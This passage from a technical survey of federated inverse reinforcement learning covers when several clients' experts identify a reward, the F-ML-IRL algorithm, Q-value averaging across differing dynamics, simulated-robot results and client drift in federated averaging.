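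$$\operatorname{rank} M = 2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$$

Cao and colleagues had proved that an equivalent condition suffices, but theirs is harder to check.

If two clients have the same dynamics and discount factor, the two halves of $M$ are identical and its rank is only $|\mathcal{S}|$. Adding experts in identical buildings makes the policy estimate more precise but does not rule out any shaping term. If the dynamics are common to all clients, as Jiang and colleagues assume, and the reward is unrestricted, a thousand clients cannot determine the reward any better than one client with plenty of data.

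Even in one building, two experts with different discount factors, one who plans far ahead and one who does not, will together reveal the reward if the actions differ enough in where they lead. Rolland and colleagues note that, by the same criterion, one expert is enough when the reward depends only on the state.

### A corridor and an alcove

In the following example, with numbers calculated for illustration, a robot works in two clients' buildings. Each building has two places, a corridor and an alcove where the robot is out of everyone's way. The robot has two actions, and γ = 0.9. *Wait* keeps it where it is in both buildings. *Go* always takes it to the other place in the first building, but works only half the time in the second because the door sticks. The true reward is 1 for each step in the alcove and 0 for each step in the corridor, whichever action the robot takes.

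The columns of $M$ are the first client's values for corridor and alcove, then the second client's. The rows are waiting in the corridor, waiting in the alcove, going from the corridor and going from the alcove:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0 & 0.1 \\ 1 & -0.9 & 0.55 & -0.45 \\ -0.9 & 1 & -0.45 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}$$

A shaping term is harmless in both buildings only if it is constant. The first two rows require both clients to use the same $v$. The third requires $v(\text{corridor}) - 0.9\,v(\text{alcove})$ to equal $0.55\,v(\text{corridor}) - 0.45\,v(\text{alcove})$, which is true only if the two values are equal. The rank is therefore 3, which is $2 \times 2 - 1$, so the two experts identify the reward. If the door did not stick, the rank would be 2.

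The policies show the same thing more directly. Let $x$ be the extra reward for waiting in the alcove instead of the corridor, and $y$ the extra reward for going when in the alcove instead of the corridor. Both are 1 in truth. Let $\ell_i$ be the log-odds that expert $i$ makes the choice that favours the alcove (waiting there, or going when in the corridor). If waiting and going pay equally on average, as they do here, solving for the soft-optimal policies gives

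$$\ell_1 = 0.95x - 0.05y \qquad\qquad \ell_2 = \frac{0.50x - 0.05y}{0.55}$$

The first expert favours the alcove 71% of the time ($\ell_1 = 0.90$) and the second 69% ($\ell_2 = 0.82$). Each expert supplies one equation in two unknowns, which is a line in the plane of possible rewards. Moving along an expert's line adds a shaping term that doesn't change behaviour in that expert's building. The two lines cross only at $x = y = 1$. Someone who knew beforehand that the reward depends only on the place could set $x = y$ and would need just one expert.

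### Why averaging separate fits can fail

Suppose each client fits a reward alone, with unlimited data, and a server averages the results. Suppose also that the first client's fit includes a shaping term with $v = 40$ in the alcove and 0 in the corridor, while the second client happens to find the true reward.

| | Wait, corridor | Go, corridor | Wait, alcove | Go, alcove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
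| First client's fit | 0 | −36 | 5 | 41 |
| Second client's fit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | −18 | 3 | 21 |

Each fit reproduces its own expert's behaviour perfectly. The average does too in the first building, because it contains half of a harmless term. In the second building, it reverses the expert's behaviour, so the robot favours the corridor 69% of the time. To be harmless there, a term that adds 2 for waiting in the alcove would have to add −9 for going from the corridor and 11 for going from the alcove. The average adds −18 and 20 instead, and the remaining −9 and +9 act as a real reward for leaving the alcove.

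Maximising the joint objective $L(\theta)$ avoids this, because a reward reaches the maximum only if it reproduces both experts' behaviour. The first client's fit in the table does not reproduce the second expert's behaviour. Only the true reward, up to a constant, reproduces both.

In practice, a client would probably not arrive at contrived-looking values like −36 and 41. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that shaping terms are perpendicular to every change in behaviour that the dynamics allow. Gradient steps on a table of rewards therefore never move along them, so a client that starts from zero ends at the smallest reward that fits its expert. In the example, averaging two such fits gives $x = 0.92$ and $y = -0.07$. This reward works well in both buildings, where the robot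 favours the alcove 71% and 70% of the time.

But the value of $y$ is badly wrong. Suppose a third building has a sloping floor, so a robot that waits rolls to the other place and a robot that drives holds its position. Under the true reward, the robot would favour the alcove 71% of the time there too, but under the averaged reward it does so only 47% of the time. Tests in the clients' own buildings would not have revealed the problem.

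Millard and Baheri merge clients' rewards after separate training and prove an error bound for the result, but they assume that each client's reward is already close to the true one. One expert's recordings cannot guarantee that unless something else, such as a short list of features, restricts the reward.

### When the experts only just determine the reward

The rank condition gives a yes-or-no answer for exactly known policies. Real clients have a limited number of recordings, so the size of the difference between their dynamics also matters. The two lines in the example cross at an angle of only 2.7°, so a slight shift in either moves the crossing point a long way. With a thousand recorded choices from each expert, half in each place, the standard error of $y$ is more than 2, while its true value is 1. Reducing this error to 0.1 would take about half a million choices from each expert.

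An expert in the sloping building would be a much better second source, because that expert's line crosses the first at 84°. With a thousand choices from each expert, the standard error of $y$ would fall below 0.1.

When the two lines cross at a narrow angle, errors in the assumed rationality also cause larger errors in the recovered reward. If the second expert's rationality were 0.9 and the learner assumed 1, the equations would give $y = 2.9$ even with unlimited data. All the results in this section assume the experts' rationality is known. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend their results to slightly suboptimal experts, which adds an error term.

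A more drastic case also has two states and γ = 0.9. Actions have no effect on where the agent goes in the first environment and a very slight effect in the second. The rank condition holds however slight that effect is. Yet the true reward multiplied by −1 fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. In a third environment, a policy trained on this reversed reward falls short of the best possible total discounted reward by about 4.81, a large gap given that the total cannot exceed 10.

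In place of the rank, they measure the angle between the two clients' sets of shaping terms. The smallest such angle is always zero because both sets contain the constants, so the second-smallest, $\theta_2$, is the one that counts. (In the example it is the angle between the lines.) Suppose a learned reward makes both experts optimal to within $\hat\varepsilon$. A policy trained on it then falls short under the true reward, in *any*, environment with the same states and actions, by at most

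$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma \sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where η and σ are constants that depend on the entropy bonus and the range of rewards. The factor $1/\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ is about 1,800 for the building with the sticking door and about 2 for the sloping one. The bound is a worst case and can be very loose. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of up to 1, the constants alone contribute a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly half a billion.

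A larger angle does seem to help, as the bound implies. On a simulated grid with wind, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gave two experts the same wind strength but different wind directions, and learned a reward from between a thousand and a million demonstrations. Stronger wind increased the angle, brought the learned reward closer to the true one, and made that reward work better under a new wind direction and with reassigned controls.

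Clients must usually estimate their dynamics as well, and a small error in $P$ can make a rank-deficient matrix appear to have full rank. Rolland and colleagues guard against this with a test that uses the second-smallest singular value of the estimated $M$, which measures how far the matrix is from losing a rank. The rank condition certainly holds for the true dynamics if this value exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2|\mathcal{A}|}\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$, where $\epsilon$ bounds the error in each transition matrix and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. In the corridor example the value is 0.042, so the test would pass only if the clients knew the chance of changing places to within about one percentage point.

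### What experts cannot reveal, and when it matters

Some features of a reward stay hidden however many experts there are. Rolland and colleagues prove this for states that include an *exogenous* variable, one that changes over time regardless of what the agent does or where it is, such as the weather or customer demand. For a delivery robot, the time of day is exogenous. If the operators' reward were 5 points lower at every moment of the rush hour, they would behave exactly as before, since they cannot shorten the rush hour. This is true in every building, so adding clients would not reveal the difference.

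It is also mostly harmless, for the same reason. A robot that cannot influence the rush hour does not need to know how unpleasant it is. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask a less demanding question, which is whether *every* reward that fits the observed experts would produce optimal behaviour in a given new environment. Their answer is that it would exactly when an expert in the new environment could not narrow down the reward any further. In terms of rank, with $M_{12}$ for the two observed clients and $M_{123}$ for the matching matrix with the new environment added, the condition is

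$$\operatorname{rank} M_{12} = \operatorname{rank} M_{123} - |\mathcal{S}|$$

A reward may transfer between environments in only one direction. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two environments where a reward taught in the first works in both, but teaching only in the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first.

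Rolland and colleagues checked their conditions in four simulated settings:

| Setting | Experts differ in | Is the reward identifiable? | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dynamics, 18 states, 5 actions | Dynamics | Yes, rank 35 of a required 35 for all 100 random seeds | Follows from identification |
| Grid, 100 states | Random movement (40% or 20%), or discount factor only | Yes | Follows from identification |
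| Grid with wind, 400 states | Wind distribution | No, wind is exogenous | Yes, to any wind distribution after four experts |
| Investment by a firm, 400 states | Volatility of productivity | No, rank 552 of a required 799 | Yes, to a much higher volatility |

In the windy grid, a fifth expert added nothing. Rolland and colleagues suspect that the limit of four is related to the number of wind directions, but they do not prove it. In the investment model, they also restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known features: sales, remaining capital and new investment. The behavior of the two experts was then enough to determine all three weights exactly, with no unknown constant. A short, well-chosen list of features can therefore help identify the reward as much as additional clients do, provided that the true reward is a weighted sum of those features.

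These experiments confirm the algebra, but they give little evidence about learning from recordings, because the algorithm received the experts' exact policies. The algorithm also solved a single set of linear equations, which requires gathering every client's policy and dynamics in one place. The algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour would suit federated clients better, because it follows a sum of ordinary IRL gradients, one per expert, and each client could compute its own locally.

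### Choosing where the experts demonstrate

Because differences between environments matter so much, it would help to choose the environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner who can set the dynamics at will and watch an expert who always takes the best action. The reward depends only on the state. The learner first offers the expert choices between pairs of states, many pairs at once, and finds the best and worst states by elimination. Then, for every other state, the expert chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the expert is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 30%, the state's reward is 30% of the way from the worst to the best. Each round of gambles halves the uncertainty for all these states at once. With 100 states and a tolerance of 1%, about 20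 environments are enough.

This recovers the reward up to a constant and a scale factor. The scale can't be recovered because it affects only how often an expert makes mistakes, and this expert makes none.

Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated 10 × 10 mazes in which the learner could only place walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried 100 random mazes and several settings of a standard IRL method. Even the best combination of a single maze and a setting misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

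In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study the case where the learner picks from a fixed list of environments and has only sampled demonstrations. Their method selects the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. They prove that the shortfall in the listed environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. An environment outside the list may have an additional error that no further data can remove, caused by parts of the reward that matter there but in none of the listed environments.

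One experiment used ten environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, and 100 demonstrations in total. It measured the worst shortfall over 1,000 new environments (multiplied by 100 here). In the "evenly different" set, rewards transferred poorly between every pair of environments. In the "unevenly different" set, only some of the environments were near-duplicates.

| Source of the 100 demonstrations | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
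|---|---|---|
| One environment, cloned policy | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| One environment, learned reward | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| All ten in turn, learned reward | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Chosen by the method throughout, learned reward | 2.9 | 12.6 |

A reward learned in one environment transferred slightly worse than a cloned policy. The usual argument for learning a reward held only when the demonstrations came from several environments. Collecting demonstrations from all ten environments in turn, which resembles a federation whose clients have equal amounts of data, worked very well when the environments differed evenly from one another, but barely beat cloning when many were near-duplicates. A federated server cannot change its clients' environments, but it could ask for more demonstrations where the dynamics are unusual, if the clients were willing to disclose something about them. Villin and colleagues have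 so far tested the method only in small tabular environments with exactly soft-optimal experts.

Different dynamics make training harder, however. If the buildings were identical, clients starting from the same θ would, with enough data, arrive at the same reward, so one merge would be enough, though shaping terms could still make that reward wrong elsewhere. When the buildings differ, each client's local training leads to a different reward, so the clients have to keep communicating. In the corridor example, suppose the clients start from zero and train fully between averagings. The true reward fits both experts, so repeated averaging eventually approaches it, but after 200 rounds $y$ would be only about 0.04, when its true value is 1. If the sloping building replaced the one with the sticking door, ten rounds would remove more than 99% of the error. With limited recordings or imperfect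 experts, no reward may fit every expert, and client drift then affects which reward the averaging settles on.

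## How do clients train one reward model together?

Federated maximum-likelihood IRL (F-ML-IRL), by Jiang and colleagues, extends federated averaging so that the clients train a reward and a policy together. Between averaging steps, each client runs an almost unchanged version of ML-IRL, the single-client method of Zeng and colleagues.

### One client's local step

Suppose a client currently has reward parameters θ and a policy π, and neither is right yet. A local step has four parts.

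1. The client evaluates its policy. For every state and action, it computes the value of taking that action now and following π afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\big(Q^\pi(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)\big)$$

2. It replaces π with a better policy, $\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \exp Q^\pi(s,a)$.
3. It picks one trajectory $\tau^E$ from its expert's recordings and generates another, $\tau^\pi$, by running the new policy.
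4. It changes the reward in favour of what the expert did, with step size α:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\Big[\sum_{(s_t,a_t) \in \tau^E} \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{(s_t,a_t) \in \tau^\pi} \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Part 1 estimates the value of the client's current policy. To find the soft-optimal policy, the client would have to repeat parts 1 and 2 until nothing changed. Part 4 therefore approximates the likelihood gradient. It uses single trajectories instead of averages, which adds noise, and the improved policy instead of the soft-optimal one, which adds bias. If the policy lags behind the reward, the client compares its expert with behaviour suited to an outdated reward. Zeng and colleagues keep the lag small by changing the reward slowly. In their robot experiments, the learning rate was 0.003 for the policy and value networks and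 0.0001 for the reward network, and the policy trained for ten episodes between reward updates.

Part 3 requires the client to run a half-trained policy in its environment. This is easy in a simulator, but few hospitals would allow it in their corridors. Zeng and colleagues list the need for online training as a limitation of ML-IRL. *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) avoids online training by using only logged data. It fits Q-values to the log while lowering the values of actions that rarely appear there. It then fits the reward to the one those Q-values imply, $Q(s,a) - \gamma \log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s',a')$. It is a single-client method, but its two parts are also a reward and a set of Q-values, so a server could probably average them in the same way.

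### A round with several clients

A round follows ordinary federated averaging, except that the clients start from a shared policy as well as a shared θ. After the local steps, the server averages both the reward parameters and the Q-values, and derives the next policy from the averaged Q-values:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \theta_i, \qquad \bar Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N Q_i(s,a), \qquad \bar\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp \bar Q(s,a)$$

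It sends $\bar\theta$ and $\bar\pi$ back to the clients, and the next round begins. (In the algorithm as Jiang and colleagues write it, the averaging counts as the last of the $T$ steps, so $T = 5$ means four local updates and one averaging.)

The building with a corridor and an alcove serves as an example, again with numbers calculated for illustration. Both clients have the version in which "go" always works, and γ = 0.9. The reward is θ for each step in the alcove and 0 in the corridor. The first expert acts soft-optimally for θ = 1 and chooses the action that leads to the alcove 71% of the time. The second has the same aim but is twice as consistent, so it behaves as though θ were 2 and chooses that action 86% of the time. Starting from the corridor, the first expert spends an average of 6.40 discounted steps in the alcove and the second spends 7.72.

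Both clients begin at θ = 0 with a policy that chooses by coin toss and spends, on average, 4.50 discounted steps in the alcove. To keep the arithmetic simple, each client uses these averages instead of sampled trajectories, with α = 0.1. After one local step, θ is 0.19 for the first client and 0.32 for the second. In the next step, they re-evaluate their policies, which now choose the alcove 54% and 57% of the time, and θ rises to 0.34 and 0.58. The server averages these two values to get 0.46.

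It also averages the Q-values, and the resulting policy chooses the alcove 56% of the time. The soft-optimal policy for θ = 0.46 would choose it 60% of the time. The first figure is lower because the clients computed their Q-values before their last change to θ. The gap closes over further rounds, and θ settles at about 1.44.

### Why the server averages the Q-values as well

If the server averaged only θ, each client would start the next round with a new reward but with Q-values suited to its old one, so its first sampled trajectories would come from the wrong policy. Averaging only the Q-values would keep returning the clients to a common policy, but their rewards would drift apart and training would end without a single reward.

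Averaging both works because the two averages nearly match. For a fixed policy, $Q^\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards plus an entropy term that does not involve the reward. So if the clients all had the same policy and the same dynamics,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N Q^\pi_{r_i} = Q^\pi_{\bar r}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N r_i$$

and the averaged Q-values would be exactly right for the averaged reward. In reality the clients' policies differ a little by the end of a round, which makes this an approximation, and a worse one the more local steps they take.

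Using neural networks adds another approximation. Jiang and colleagues average the networks' parameters, but the resulting network does not in general compute the average of the original networks' outputs. Two networks can even represent the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging their parameters could then produce a network that no longer represents that function. Restarting every client from the same networks each round makes this much less likely.

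In the corridor example, averaging the Q-values makes no difference to the final reward, because a client can compute them exactly and needs only one evaluation to correct a bad starting policy. A simulated robot's value network improves only gradually, so the client's starting point matters much more. Jiang and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots, Ant and Walker2d, with demonstrations of 200 and 1,000 steps. Averaging both quantities gave a higher return than averaging either one alone, and without averaging the Q-values, the results could vary drastically. This is decent evidence for averaging both, but doing so requires each client to send more, which gives the server more information from which to infer something about the recordings.

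### When the dynamics differ

The argument for averaging Q-values requires all clients to have the same dynamics, which Jiang and colleagues assume throughout. Without this assumption, the local steps would still work, because each client can evaluate its policy in its own building, but the server would be averaging Q-values from buildings with different dynamics.

Jin, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity*, study this for ordinary Q-learning, where the clients already know the reward. They prove that periodically averaging the clients' Q-values converges to the Q-values of an "imaginary environment", which averages the clients' transition probabilities and may not resemble any client's actual environment.

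In the building with the sloping floor, a waiting robot rolls to the other place and a driving robot stays put, the reverse of what happens in the corridor building. In the imaginary building that averages the two, waiting and driving each lead to either place with probability one half, so the robot has no control over where it goes. Averaging the Q-values also removes any difference between the actions. Under the true reward, driving from the corridor has a Q-value of 12.07 in the corridor building and 11.17 in the sloping one, and the values for waiting are swapped. Both actions average 11.62, so the averaged policy chooses each half the time in both buildings, although each expert makes the choice that favours the alcove 71% of the time. The clients might still learn a good reward if they could correct their policies quickly enough after each averaging, but the policy that the server hands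 out at the end would be useless.

These two buildings are opposites, and the damage is smaller when the buildings are similar. For a fixed policy, Jin and colleagues show that the average of its values in the clients' environments differs from its value in the imaginary one by at most $\gamma\kappa/(1-\gamma)^2$, where κ measures how far the clients' dynamics depart from their average. At γ = 0.99 the factor multiplying κ is 9,900, so the guarantee is only informative when the environments are almost identical. They also show that the average of the clients' values need not be the value in any single environment. The policy that is best on average can depend on where the robot starts, which never happens within a single environment.

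Taking more local steps between averagings can also increase the number of samples needed. In *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments*, Wang, Yang and Su (2024) prove that when the environments' dynamics differ, taking $E$ local steps between averagings eventually requires about $E$ times as many samples as averaging after every step, for a wide range of step sizes. The increase is much smaller when the environments are identical. In their simulations with a fixed step size, the error fell quickly, then rose and levelled off.

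Jin and colleagues suggest averaging most of each network and keeping a small part private to represent the client's own environment. A simpler change to F-ML-IRL would be to average only the reward and let each client keep its own Q-values. The experiment on Ant and Walker2d is evidence against this version, but all the clients in that experiment had the same dynamics, which is the case where shared Q-values are most useful.

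### Results on simulated robots

Jiang and colleagues tested F-ML-IRL on five robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: the four-legged Ant, the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper, and Humanoid. Each client had one trajectory, either 1,000 steps long or cut to 200, from one pre-trained demonstrator. The demonstrators had seven skill levels. Runs with three clients used the middle three levels, and runs with five clients used the middle five. Training lasted 200 rounds with $T = 5$, and each result is an average over three random seeds. To reduce noise, the clients sampled ten policy trajectories per update instead of one.

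Jiang and colleagues ran the competing methods on each client separately, with no communication, and averaged the scores across clients. These methods were ML-IRL; behaviour cloning; GAIL, which trains a policy until a classifier cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's; and f-IRL, which searches for a reward whose policy visits the same states as the expert. The researchers also ran ML-IRL on all the clients' demonstrations pooled together. The table gives the returns with five clients and their spread across seeds. It omits behaviour cloning and GAIL, which scored lower than F-ML-IRL everywhere.

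| Robot | Steps in each demonstration | F-ML-IRL | ML-IRL alone | f-IRL alone | ML-IRL, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 200 | 6,434 ± 56 | 6,234 ± 87 | 5,736 ± 168 | 6,289 ± 76 |
| Ant | 1,000 | 6,445 ± 138 | 6,201 ± 89 | 5,581 ± 126 | 6,311 ± 54 |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | 12,046 ± 167 | 12,652 ± 219 | 13,770 ± 674 | 13,104 ± 255 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 12,361 ± 11 | 13,317 ± 263 | 13,346 ± 518 | 14,061 ± 236 |
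| Hopper | 200 | 3,549 ± 16 | 3,575 ± 91 | 3,511 ± 160 | 3,593 ± 86 |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 3,705 ± 62 | 3,655 ± 109 | 3,532 ± 66 | 3,658 ± 52 |
| Humanoid | 200 | 5,899 ± 36 | 5,895 ± 184 | 5,598 ± 271 | 5,897 ± 37 |
| Humanoid | 1,000 | 5,820 ± 41 | 5,761 ± 219 | 5,505 ± 136 | 5,774 ± 54 |
| Walker2d | 200 | 4,481 ± 42 | 4,903 ± 219 | 5,576 ± 175 | 5,136 ± 89 |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 5,793 ± 20 | 5,770 ± 134 | 5,721 ± 78 | 5,948 ± 58 |

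Including the three-client runs, F-ML-IRL scored higher than every method trained alone in 12 of 20 settings. In nine of those 12, its lead over the runner-up was smaller than the larger of the two methods' spreads. The other three were all on Ant, where it led by 3% to 6%. Each result comes from only three seeds, so Ant is the only robot with good evidence that federating helped.

Clients may not have had much to gain from training together on these tasks. When Zeng and colleagues gave a single learner 1, 5 and 10 expert trajectories, ML-IRL scored 3,122, 3,200 and 2,943 on Hopper, and 4,984, 5,190 and 5,012 on Ant. If one long trajectory from a competent expert is nearly enough, other clients' trajectories cannot add much. Federated IRL should be most useful where each client's own data are inadequate, which these tasks hardly test.

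It is also unclear how much of the gain on Ant comes from a better reward. Five clients training together generate five times as many simulated trajectories as one client does in the same number of steps, and all of these trajectories are used to train the shared Q-values, so part of the gain could come from a better-trained policy instead. The baseline is an average over clients that train alone, so it does not show whether the client with the best demonstrator gained anything by joining.

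### HalfCheetah and Walker2d

F-ML-IRL scored lower than ML-IRL trained alone in all four HalfCheetah settings and in three of the four Walker2d settings. Pooling the same demonstrations raised ML-IRL's score by 2% to 6% over training alone in every setting on both robots, so the other clients' data were useful. The federated training itself is therefore a more likely cause of the lower scores than the mixture of good and bad demonstrators. The problem could lie in the local steps, the averaging of networks, or both.

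Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of local steps, $T$, from 5 to 50 on Ant and found that fewer steps generally gave better results. They did not repeat this test on HalfCheetah or Walker2d, where it would have been most informative.

The choice of IRL method sometimes mattered more than sharing data. With 200-step demonstrations on either of these robots, clients that ran f-IRL on only their own demonstrations outscored ML-IRL trained on all clients' demonstrations (5,576 to 5,136 on Walker2d with five clients). Longer demonstrations also helped, at least on Walker2d, where making them five times as long raised F-ML-IRL's score with five clients from 4,481 to 5,793.

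### More clients

Jiang and colleagues tried 3, 5, 7, 10, 20 and 30 clients on Hopper with 1,000-step demonstrations. Training took more rounds to converge as the number of clients grew, but it reached a higher return than ML-IRL with one client's demonstration. They attribute the slower convergence to the extra variance from more clients and data sets.

Training did not break down with 30 clients, which is encouraging. But there were only seven levels of demonstrator, so many of the 30 clients presumably held data similar to another client's. This makes the experiment a better test of the number of clients than of their diversity. Each added client also brought more data and more simulated experience, and either could explain the higher return.

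### Is pooled training an upper bound?

F-ML-IRL scored higher than ML-IRL trained on the pooled demonstrations in 10 of the 20 settings, although Jiang and colleagues call pooled training an upper bound. Many of these differences are noise. In seven of the ten, F-ML-IRL's lead was smaller than the larger of the two methods' spreads, and on Humanoid with five clients and short demonstrations it was less than 2 points out of nearly 5,900. Pooled training's leads were mostly larger. If we count only differences that exceed both spreads, pooled training scored higher in eight settings and F-ML-IRL in three. All eight were on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where F-ML-IRL scored 3% to 13% lower.

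Federated training can score higher than pooled training, as it clearly does twice on Ant and once on Humanoid, because the scores measure return under the true reward, not the likelihood of the demonstrations. Pooling all the data would maximise that likelihood only with a perfect optimiser, which the pooled learner is not. When some demonstrators are poor, a reward that fits their mistakes closely can also produce a clumsy robot, so a slightly worse fit may earn a higher return. The pooled scores are still the best available estimate of what the clients lose by keeping their data apart. By that estimate, the loss is small on three robots and noticeable on two.

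### What the scores leave out

All these numbers are returns in the original environment, so they do not show whether the reward is accurate or would work in other environments. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that imitation can already perform well in the original environment.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of the problem. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent behaves perfectly while it can reach A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three, instead of B.

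Gleave and colleagues also found that policies trained alongside a reward performed much better than policies trained on it afterwards. The task was to steer a point around a wall to a goal. Two versions of AIRL, an IRL method that trains a reward and a policy against each other, produced policies with returns of −5.1 and −5.4, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. When the researchers froze the two learned rewards and trained new policies from scratch in the same maze, the returns fell to −30.7 and −27.3. The rewards had been adequate only for the transitions that the original policies made. F-ML-IRL also trains its policy and reward together, so its policy could achieve a high return even if its reward had the same fault.

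In a simulator, where the true reward is available, it is possible to check the learned one directly. Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC. It first removes potential shaping from both rewards, then computes their correlation ρ over a broad range of transitions:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Measured over random behaviour in the maze, the two AIRL rewards were 0.78 and 0.57 away from the true one. A reward learned from comparisons between trajectories was only 0.07 away, and a new policy trained on it did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. However, EPIC evaluates rewards on transitions that may be physically impossible, where a learned reward can take almost any value. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) corrects for this by using an approximate model of the dynamics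 to stay close to the transitions in the training data.

A more practical test is to freeze the reward, change the environment and train a new policy. Zeng and colleagues did this with their disabled four-legged robot, but Jiang and colleagues did not repeat it for F-ML-IRL. The test can reveal differences between methods that perform similarly in the original environment. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour cloning and IQ-Learn were competitive in a simulated recommendation system before the environment changed. When changes led the new policies into states the demonstrations rarely covered, IQ-Learn's return fell by about 17 percentage points for every additional 10% of time spent in those states. The paper's own reward model showed no clear decline.

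The ranking of methods can depend on the test. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by 202 ships in the Canadian Arctic. A neural-network reward predicted the moves of unseen ships better than a linear one, improving the likelihood by 51%. But the complete routes it generated were 12 to 14 times too long, while those from the linear reward were about three quarters of the right length. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues then froze the rewards and trained new navigators from scratch. The neural-network reward did better again, and navigators trained on it reached their destinations 59% of the time.

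## Does joint training converge when the clients' data differ?

With federated averaging, the server's parameters usually converge, but they can converge to the wrong values because each client drifts towards its own optimum between averaging steps. An example with two clients, each with one parameter, shows how large the error can be.

### Client drift in one dimension

Suppose the clients minimise these two losses (in IRL, the loss is the negative of the log-likelihood):

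$$f_1(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2, \qquad f_2(\theta) = \tfrac{5}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$$

The two clients' losses have optima at 0 and 1 and curvatures (second derivatives) of 1 and 5. Their gradients, $\theta$ and $5(\theta-1)$, sum to zero at the joint optimum, $\theta = 5/6 \approx 0.833$.

With a step size of 0.1, each local step takes the first client 10% of the way to 0 and the second client 50% of the way to 1. After $T$ steps from a common θ, the clients are at $0.9^T\theta$ and $1 - 0.5^T(1-\theta)$. The server's average stops changing when it equals the θ that the clients started from:

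$$\theta_T = \frac{1 - 0.5^T}{2 - 0.9^T - 0.5^T}$$

For $T = 1$ this is 0.833, the right answer. For $T = 10$ it is 0.605, and as $T$ grows it approaches 0.5, the plain average of the two local optima. The second client nearly reaches its optimum in a few steps and then barely moves, while the first keeps moving towards its own. Extra local steps therefore move the result towards the optimum of the client with the flatter loss.

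Smaller steps reduce the error but take longer. The last column shows how many rounds are needed to cover 99% of the distance from the starting point to the final value.

| Step size | Local steps | Final value | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.833 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.605 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.808 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.831 | 155 |

A common remedy is to start with large steps and shrink them during training, which removes the error in the limit. In this example, ten small local steps per round take longer than one large step and still miss the optimum by 0.026.

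### When drift does no harm

Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, derive the error for smooth, strongly convex losses, meaning losses whose curvature is never less than some positive amount. If the clients use exact gradients and a small step size α, then to a first approximation

$$\theta_T - \theta^* \approx \frac{\alpha(T-1)}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N H^{-1}(H_i - H)\,g_i$$

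Here $\theta^*$ is the joint optimum, $g_i$ and $H_i$ are the gradient and curvature of client $i$'s loss at $\theta^*$, and $H$ is the average curvature. With a step size of 0.01 and ten local steps, the formula gives −0.025 for the two clients above, close to the actual −0.026.

Each term multiplies a client's gradient by the difference between that client's curvature and the average. The error is zero if all the clients share an optimum, since every $g_i$ is then zero. (If both optima were at 1, the server would reach 1 for any $T$.) To first order, the error is also zero if the curvatures are equal, even when the optima are far apart.

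In IRL, the clients' local optima coincide if all the experts share a reward, act soft-optimally for it and supply ample data, and if each client's data identify the reward. If one client's data alone cannot identify it, the true reward is still optimal for every client, but averaging may approach it extremely slowly, as in the corridor example.

Scarce data pushes the clients' local optima apart, and more data brings them closer together. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the squared error of the fitted weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of expert trajectories. With a hundred times as many trajectories, the local optima would be about a tenth as far apart. The result also holds when the experts do not fit the model, but each client then converges to its own best fit. If the experts differ in skill or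 want different things, those best fits stay apart however much data the clients collect.

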